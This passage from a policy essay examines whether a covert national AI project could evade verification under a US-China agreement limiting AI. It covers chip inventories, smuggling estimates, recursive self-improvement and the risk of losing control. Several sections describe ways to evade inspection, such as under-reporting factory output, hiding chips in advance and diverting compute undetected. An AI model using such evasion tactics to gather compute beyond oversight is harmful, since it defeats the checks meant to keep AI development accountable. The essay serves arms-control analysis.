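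The strongest verification systems Baker describes also played little part in the four cases. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites and other remote sensors, and North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the IAEA gained its stronger inspection powers. Inspectors in Iraq had even greater powers after 1991, but Iraq already had weapons programmes to hide when they arrived.

Baker's encouraging finding rests on few real tests. He knows of no state that has tried to build a secret plant for producing bomb material while under the IAEA's stronger rules, the Additional Protocol. The network that monitors for nuclear explosions detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them. He also reports that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's 1990 crash programme, which was to use safeguarded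 fuel, is very nearly an exception.

The clean record of the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons is just as hard to interpret. Baker notes that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more of these weapons than the treaties allowed. Inspections may have deterred them, or they may already have had as many as they wanted.

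## Could a large AI project be hidden from the other parties to an agreement?

As of late November 2026, no agreement between states limited how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power ("compute") a country may use to build one. The evidence about hiding an AI project therefore comes from proposals, estimates and the smuggling of AI chips into China.

### What the United States and China have agreed

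American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in September 2026, just before Xi Jinping visited the White House (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the visit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

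The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Their next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

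Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just pressed a button when a computer recommended it.

The proposals for stricter limits come from outside government. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to kill everyone if developed soon. A team there has drafted an agreement to halt work on it. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the American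 group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Who says a rival would cheat?

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal would be if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays both remarks from Reuters. It also quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst who distrusts the American companies for much the same reason: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

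China's government has been equally suspicious. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the slowdown proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

These critics mostly fear a rival that never accepts limits. The MIRI team also hears a narrower objection, that China would sign an agreement, start a covert AI project and escape detection. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, but only if each side was confident enough that the other was also constrained. That confidence would have to come from verification.

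### What there is to observe

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that governments can control compute more easily than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find and count them, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Nuclear smuggling was easier in this respect because ordinary workshops, which could not copy an ASML machine, could make centrifuge parts for Abdul Qadeer Khan's network.

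Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling. A hundred thousand of them would need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Newer chips need less power for the same computing, but a big data centre still requires a substation and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon would have used a tiny fraction of that power.

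A covert project could spread its chips over several smaller sites, which would slow it somewhat, or put them in a data centre that everyone knows about. In the second case, the project would be as hard to recognise from outside as the Soviet biological weapons plants were.

| Activity | Visible from outside? | Resembles lawful work? | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Usually | No | The missiles and silos |
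| Uranium enrichment | Not always, since plants can be small | Yes, enrichment for power stations | Uranium particles |
| Making biological weapons | Rarely | Yes, vaccine and drug production | Microbes, unless staff sterilise the plant |
| Training a large AI model | Usually, from the building and its power supply | Yes, running or training permitted models | Files that staff can move or delete |

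A hidden project's staff could also give it away. The MIRI team puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and says many people believe only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If those few hundred stopped publishing or moved to a remote town, intelligence services might notice. One of them might also defect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did from the Soviet biological weapons programme. But that programme hid its purpose from many of its own staff, and the technicians who maintain a data centre need not know what its chips are computing.

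Inspectors would also learn less from watching researchers if AI systems did much of the research. The MIRI team gives this as a reason to reach an agreement soon. In September a Chinese standards body wrote that AI was already showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", so there may not be much time to reach one.

### How inspectors could count and check chips

The MIRI proposal starts with an inventory of existing AI chips. Governments would gather most of them into declared data centres and use suppliers' sales records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers to look for any that were missing. Inspectors would also watch the chip factories, where they might install cameras, count components at each stage of production and confirm that the manufacturer destroyed the defective ones.

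Inspectors visiting a declared data centre could then compare the chips on site with the inventory. Like the IAEA's early safeguards in Iraq, this check alone would miss anything the state had not declared.

A chip's location does not reveal what it computes, so the parties would also need to verify how the chips are used. The simplest way is to switch them off and confirm that they draw no power, but then nobody can use them. At the other extreme, a mechanism built into each chip could classify its work and report anything forbidden. No such mechanism exists yet, and the MIRI team expects that making one secure would take years.

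For training runs in between, the proposal is that anyone using more than 10²² operations should report the run and hand over the code. Inspectors, probably using software, would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the threshold in about seven hours. A covert project could not easily test a new method at scale on monitored chips without exceeding that threshold.

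Much AI research needs far less compute than that. The team cites early research which found that about two-thirds of recent innovations were developed on hardware less powerful than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used fewer than 10²² operations. Chip controls alone would therefore stop only about a third of them. For the rest, the team suggests placing foreign auditors inside AI companies, much as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. But it has not yet settled on a workable definition of the research it wants to forbid.

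Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement within one country, in which an independent evaluator would have continuing access to a company's training runs. The analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms but do not have outside evaluators in the laboratories. Either kind of domestic oversight could give foreign inspectors a starting point, but it would not reassure a rival that suspected the government itself of running a hidden project.

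### How much could stay hidden?

A member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips supply it. States might hide chips before the agreement began, or buy large numbers of gaming processors and modify them. The researcher thinks other governments would probably notice the second method. The researcher also assumes that governments are alarmed enough about AI to accept very intrusive inspections.

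The AI Futures Project considered a more determined adversary. It assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal, and that both China's diversion and the US effort to stop it are competent. It estimated that China could have diverted between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal starts, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still have strong suspicions long before it had proof, as it did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

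The table compares these estimates with an estimate of past smuggling from Epoch AI, an American research organisation. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while the AI Futures scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029.

| Source | What it estimates | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
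| MIRI | Chips that monitoring would miss | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5% of 20 million |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert before a deal | About 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4% of 200 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About 1.5 to 8% of 20 million |

In the first two estimates, a hidden project would have a small share of the world's compute, but it could still be large. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. In one branch of the AI Futures scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

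Neither forecast is based on experience with an actual inspection system. The MIRI researcher says nobody knows the number, and the AI Futures team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Of the three, only smuggling has already happened.

### What is known about chip smuggling

The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. About half of that total comes from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

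Epoch AI then estimated the total in two ways. One started from the known cases and allowed for undetected ones, which gave a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody has measured. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, but 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considered that whole range and used a median of 25 per cent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

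The analysis outlet ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. That gives Epoch AI's estimate only limited independent support, because both built on work by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

### Why smuggling is imperfect evidence

China never agreed to the export controls, so Chinese buyers of smuggled chips were not cheating on an arms control agreement. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and dozens of distributors advertised them online. American officials had no right to search Chinese data centres for them. Under a verified agreement, sellers would have to hide from inspectors and, if their government was complying, from their own police. A state might therefore be able to conceal less than the smuggling record suggests.

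The smuggling estimate could also understate how much a government could hide. The known smugglers were mostly private traders who had to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government could order its own companies to hand over chips, invent records to cover the loss and guard the site as a military secret. Epoch AI also counted only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The United States tightened its rules on such remote access on 16 November, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

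Smuggling bears more directly on a future agreement because it makes the first inventory harder to check. If foreign governments don't know whether 300,000 or 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents are in China, they can't tell whether a Chinese declaration is complete. Some chips will also have broken or been scrapped without any record, so inspectors could have the same trouble accounting for them as they had with Iraq's missing growth medium.

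Investigators have also tended to find smuggling after the chips were delivered. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, so it is easier to detect smuggling eventually than to intercept the chips. Detection after delivery might be too late for an arms control agreement.

### Chips made at home or hidden in advance

The narrow supply chain helps inspectors only while countries depend on it. China is building its own, partly because of American export controls. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still get and that China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, foreign suppliers' sales records will be of little use for estimating how many chips it has, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

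A secret factory would be difficult to build, but the operator of a declared one could under-report its output. Chip factories normally discard many defective chips. If a factory starts a million chips a year and its operator reports that 50 per cent are defective when only 45 per cent are, the operator gains 50,000 undeclared working chips a year. The MIRI proposal therefore has inspectors watch the disposal of defective chips.

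The larger problem is probably chips hidden before an agreement is signed, like North Korea's early plutonium and Libya's mustard shells. A government that expected an agreement could start setting chips aside while buying them was still legal. Unlike plutonium, chips wear out within years, so the hidden stock would shrink if the parties controlled new production. The MIRI team knows of no good estimate of how quickly this would happen.

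### Secrets and software

Inspectors who check what a chip computes may see secrets their own government would want. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copied them would have the product of an enormous investment. Data centres may also do military and intelligence work. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections that expose too much applies especially to AI, because the secrets inspectors see could be copied and used almost at once.

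A chip equivalent of the INF Treaty's missile sensor would confirm that a computation was allowed without revealing anything else about it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that research on such tools has begun, and compares it to Project Vela, the American programme to detect nuclear tests, and to the joint Soviet-American measurements of 1988. Verifying a computation without seeing it may be harder, because those efforts had an explosion to measure.

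The MIRI team replies that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections and even threaten to destroy data centres they could not check. That is plausible, but leaders who were sure of the danger would also have little reason to cheat. The harder case is a government that is worried enough to sign but still thinks it could control superintelligence if it built it first. It would have a motive both to cheat and to keep inspectors away from its best work.

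Software creates a further difficulty, because someone can memorize an idea for a more efficient algorithm and take it across a border. In the online debate about AI 2040, one participant proposed stationing Chinese researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. The AI Futures Project would let the world's stock of chips grow but try to slow the improvement of algorithms, reasoning that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. If that effort failed and a few thousand chips could do what now takes hundreds of thousands, even a chip inventory that was 99.9 per cent complete could miss a dangerous project.

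## Would secret AI progress compound in a way that secret weapons did not?

Secret AI progress might compound because AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so a better system might help its owner build a still better one. Secret weapons did not work this way. A hidden warhead does not build the next warhead, and Iraq's centrifuges could not have designed better centrifuges. A few hundred thousand hidden chips would matter little if they gave a cheat only a slightly better chatbot, but if progress compounds, a violation that began small could become decisive before anyone responded.

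### How a small lead might grow

Suppose a government signs an agreement that limits AI but keeps some chips out of the inventory. It copies its best model at the time and uses it to look for more efficient ways to train models. With those methods, the same chips produce a better model, which finds the next improvements sooner. If each round takes less time than the one before, the project could make modest progress for years and then pass every open project within months. Other governments might notice nothing alarming until then. The government would then have to turn its better AI into power over its rivals, for instance by using it to design weapons or break into their networks.

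Among earlier violators, the nearest equivalent to this compounding was know-how. German submarine designers and North Korean centrifuge engineers got better with practice, but only at an ordinary human pace.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and thought an "intelligence explosion" was bound to follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote him but disagree that an explosion is inevitable. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the machine might have to wait for something it could not get by thinking, such as chips for experiments.

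### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues are nine economists who ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. A covert project would be close to that position, since it could not easily recruit staff or buy hardware. Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The variable e is the proportional increase in research effort that results from AI becoming one point more capable. The variable c is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

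They set r at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and put c at about 6.5. So e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

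The figures they found imply less than that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of each new input, but a project with no new inputs gradually slows down.

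The 9 per cent figure could be too high or too low. It rests on the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers that they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the figure is also an average over the whole period, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

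Two of the economists work at METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note published by METR (2026), they call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimates a 60 per cent chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about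 what AI could do without human help, and even full automation might not speed up progress if improvements became harder to find.

So far, AI agents working alone seem best at finding easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots picking low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements, which together cut the training time by a factor of 33, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours. Six AI models made only small contributions when they started from a highly optimised version. This is weak evidence about new problems, where more easy improvements may remain.

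A covert project would also miss some of the feedback that helps open companies grow. When a company's AI improves, its revenue grows and it can buy more chips. A hidden project has no customers, and even a generous government might not be able to get it more chips without exposing it. Isolation has another disadvantage in the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where sharing improvements can make a whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress would be. Governments still have reason for caution, because in the same model progress can become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up.

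### How far could a hidden project get?

The covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the project has about 0.5 per cent of the research compute.

Nobody knows exactly how research speed depends on compute. A simple assumption is that

speed = sᵃ

where s is the project's share of research compute, a is an exponent between 0 and 1, and a speed of 1 is the pace of open research without an agreement. If a is 0.5, speed varies with the square root of compute. The hidden project then moves at 7 per cent of full speed and needs about 14 years to make one year's progress. If a is 0.3, it moves at 20 per cent of full speed and needs about 5 years. Both exponents are assumed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt they cite to measure how well researchers can substitute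 for experimental compute as inconclusive.

But honest parties would not be moving at full speed, since the agreement is meant to slow them down. The cheat might also learn from their research. The next table shows, in years of full-speed progress, how far ahead or behind in algorithms the hidden project would be after ten years if it started level.

| Speed of open projects | Share of their ideas that leaks | Hidden project if a = 0.5 | Hidden project if a = 0.3 |
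|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 9.3 years behind | 8.0 years behind |
| 20% | None | 1.3 years behind | About level |
| 20% | Half | 0.3 years behind | 1.0 year ahead |
| 20% | All | 0.7 years ahead | 2.0 years ahead |
| 0% (full halt) | Nothing to leak | 0.7 years ahead | 2.0 years ahead |

If every idea the honest parties develop leaks to the cheat, the cheat's lead is the same as under a full halt, because in both cases the honest parties gain nothing that the cheat lacks, and everything the cheat discovers adds to its lead.

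A hidden project with better algorithms could still have less capable AI, because in the economists' model capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the compute used for training. If the project's largest training run had 1/200 of the compute of the largest open one, its algorithms would have to be 200 times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take almost five years of full-speed progress, so even the two-year lead in the table would leave the project far short.

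A full halt removes this protection, because the honest parties stop using their data centres to train better models. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project accepted that 100,000 hidden chips might give a cheat an advantage under a complete halt, though they would give little under the project's plan. During a decade of negotiations, a covert project might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and come within a few years of fully automating AI research. A stricter agreement could therefore be more vulnerable to the same number of hidden chips, unless it also made them easier to find.

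With feedback, each year's worth of progress takes less time than the last. Suppose, as a strong assumption, that each one doubles the project's research speed. If a is 0.3, the first year's worth takes about 3.5 years, the second takes 1.8 and the third takes less than one. If a is 0.5, they take about 10, 5 and 2.6 years. People worry about this pattern, in which very little happens for a long time and then a great deal happens quickly.

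But the open projects would benefit from the same feedback. Running at full speed, they would make the first year's progress in under nine months and the second year's in about four more. Feedback helps whoever has more chips, and it favours the cheat only to the extent that the others have agreed not to use it.

The example favors the cheat by holding the hidden project's compute constant. One participant in the discussion thought most chips would fail after about five years of use. At that rate, a project that needed fourteen years would have to replace its chips at least twice without being caught.

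### Do better algorithms need many chips?

The result depends heavily on the exponent, so it matters whether researchers can make progress on little hardware. According to MIRI's discussion of chip controls, about two-thirds of recent innovations came from work on fewer than 16 H100s, which suggests that they often can. The contest to train a small model suggests the same. If most progress were like this, the exponent would be closer to zero and a covert project would lose much less speed by being small. At an exponent of 0.1, a project with 0.5 per cent of the compute would move at 59 per cent of full speed.

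A count of innovations reveals little about how much each was worth, though, or how much hardware was needed to benefit from it. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones, which is less than half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If this pattern were extreme, a project that stopped adding chips would eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms were.

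Companies also use a lot of compute to test ideas. By one estimate, experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. AI systems that did research would need chips too, so a hidden project would have to divide its stock between running them and testing their ideas.

This evidence comes from an industry that expected more chips every year, so it had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers neglected other kinds of algorithm for that reason. A project short of chips would have a strong incentive to find those algorithms. An exponent near zero looks too favourable to the cheat on present evidence, but a new method that worked on modest hardware could change that.

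### Would ideas reach the cheat?

The AI Futures Project wants to slow the development of new algorithms because violators can use them. But its plan also makes AI research public, which lets each country see what the others are doing and gives a covert project the results.

In one example from the scenario, quoted in a debate with the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company finds promising signs in 2031 that it could build AI that learns on the job from little data. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents settle the dispute. But the early results are already public, and the scenario describes this kind of advance as a huge gift to any covert project.

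Some AI improvements spread more easily than others. A new model design may fit in a short paper, but a large collection of training tasks, or code written for one company's hardware, is much harder to copy without stealing the files. A cheat would gain less from open research if an agreement steered it towards improvements that are hard to copy.

Banning a method would not stop a violator that could work out the method alone, as a reader pointed out in reply to *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project. A ban could even help the violator by identifying a promising method and stopping everyone else from using it.

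### From better software to power

A government with the best AI in the world would still have to use it to defeat or coerce a rival, and many ways of doing so require factories. One participant in the discussion argued that a hidden AI would probably have to build robots, use them to build more robots and chips, and then build drones. Other countries would see the construction and could bomb it. The exception would be AI so advanced that it could produce an unstoppable army in a basement, without any supporting industry.

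Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. Running a factory or a military campaign is messy. Attacks on computer networks are a more plausible use of a hidden lead, because they need neither factories nor soldiers and the victim may not know who is responsible. Such attacks could do great damage, but to be decisive against a nuclear power they would also have to prevent retaliation, and missile submarines at sea are hard to find or to reach through a network.

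A covert project might not need to build an industry if it could take over an existing one. *AI 2040* describes a hypothetical world with vast data centres and many robots that a government could repurpose. If a state had 20 million H100-equivalents in declared data centres, seizing them would let the hidden project run its methods on 40 times as much compute almost at once. Like Germany's breakout in 1935, this one would start from a base prepared in secret, but seizing computers takes far less time than building submarines. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for adding "dry tinder", a growing stock of chips that governments could quickly redirect if the agreement broke down.

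The plan's answer is to let the United States and China each destroy the other's data centres. In the debate with the AI Futures Project, a critic argued that this differs from nuclear deterrence because radar can detect a missile launch, while the sign of dangerous AI progress might be a divided panel of experts. Leaders might hesitate to attack on such evidence, or might attack for some unrelated reason. A rival suddenly expelling inspectors and taking control of its data centres would be a much clearer sign, but there might be little time to respond.

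In the same exchange, the two sides disagreed sharply about the value of a short lead. The critic put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and was unsure that AI would advance fast enough for that lead to bring dominance. China makes more industrial robots, drones and electricity than the United States, all of which would help it use whatever AI it had. One of the plan's authors replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Nobody can test either claim yet. For a gap of a few months to be fatal, AI would have to progress very quickly and the leader would have to turn its software into usable power within those months, so a fast research loop would not be enough.

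### Would fear of losing control deter a cheat?

A government that secretly built superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas a nuclear weapon, apart from accidents, does what its owner wants. Some participants in the discussion therefore doubted that either superpower would cheat on a strict agreement. A covert project would also be poorly placed to solve this control problem, because it would have a small staff and no outside experts to check its work.

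Another participant replied that fear would change where the states set the limit but would not stop them from exceeding it. A state that cheats gets the whole advantage of going a little further, while the risk of disaster falls on everyone. Suppose going 10 per cent beyond the limit brought a useful military advantage and a 1 per cent risk of losing control. An ambitious government might accept that risk even though a cautious world would forbid it.

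This reply is convincing for small steps and much less so for large ones. A government that goes well beyond the limit endangers itself, because a superintelligence that escaped control would be unlikely to spare the country that built it. But a project that advances by small steps never reaches an obvious point at which to stop, and the feedback argument describes a series of small steps.

Fear of the technology also does much less to restrain a government that thinks its rival is cheating. Such a government may conclude that someone will build the dangerous AI anyway and that it had better be first. False suspicion could also help officials who wanted a hidden project of their own, much as the KGB used a supposed American threat to justify the Soviet biological weapons programme to its scientists.

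### Is a small chance of success enough?

A covert project would have to escape detection and progress fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project put the chance of both at less than 10 per cent and concluded that cheating would not be worth attempting, according to a passage of its scenario that a reader quoted on the project's blog. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, likewise report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

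The estimate is for a deal that starts about a year before AI can take over programmers' work. *Additional research for Plan A* says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started after that point. A violator could then begin with a copy of a model that already did much of the research, and would have less left to discover in secret.

Even a low chance of success might tempt a government to cheat. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a very large gain can tempt a government that will probably be caught, and control of superintelligence might be the largest gain in history. A chance of success just under 10 per cent would deter governments only if they expected a severe penalty. One participant put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70 per cent and expected other countries to bomb it, but in a scenario where countries were so alarmed that they had already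 destroyed the machines that make advanced chips. If countries were less alarmed, they might respond as weakly as they did to many of the violators since 1919.

The reader who quoted the estimate made a different objection, that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the agreement and running a covert project even if the project failed. The country that is behind does have the most to gain from a slowdown, but China would get that benefit by complying too. A covert project would put the benefit at risk, because if the United States discovered the project, it might leave the agreement and return to full speed with far more chips. Signing and complying is therefore the safest course for a country that is behind and mainly wants to slow its rival.
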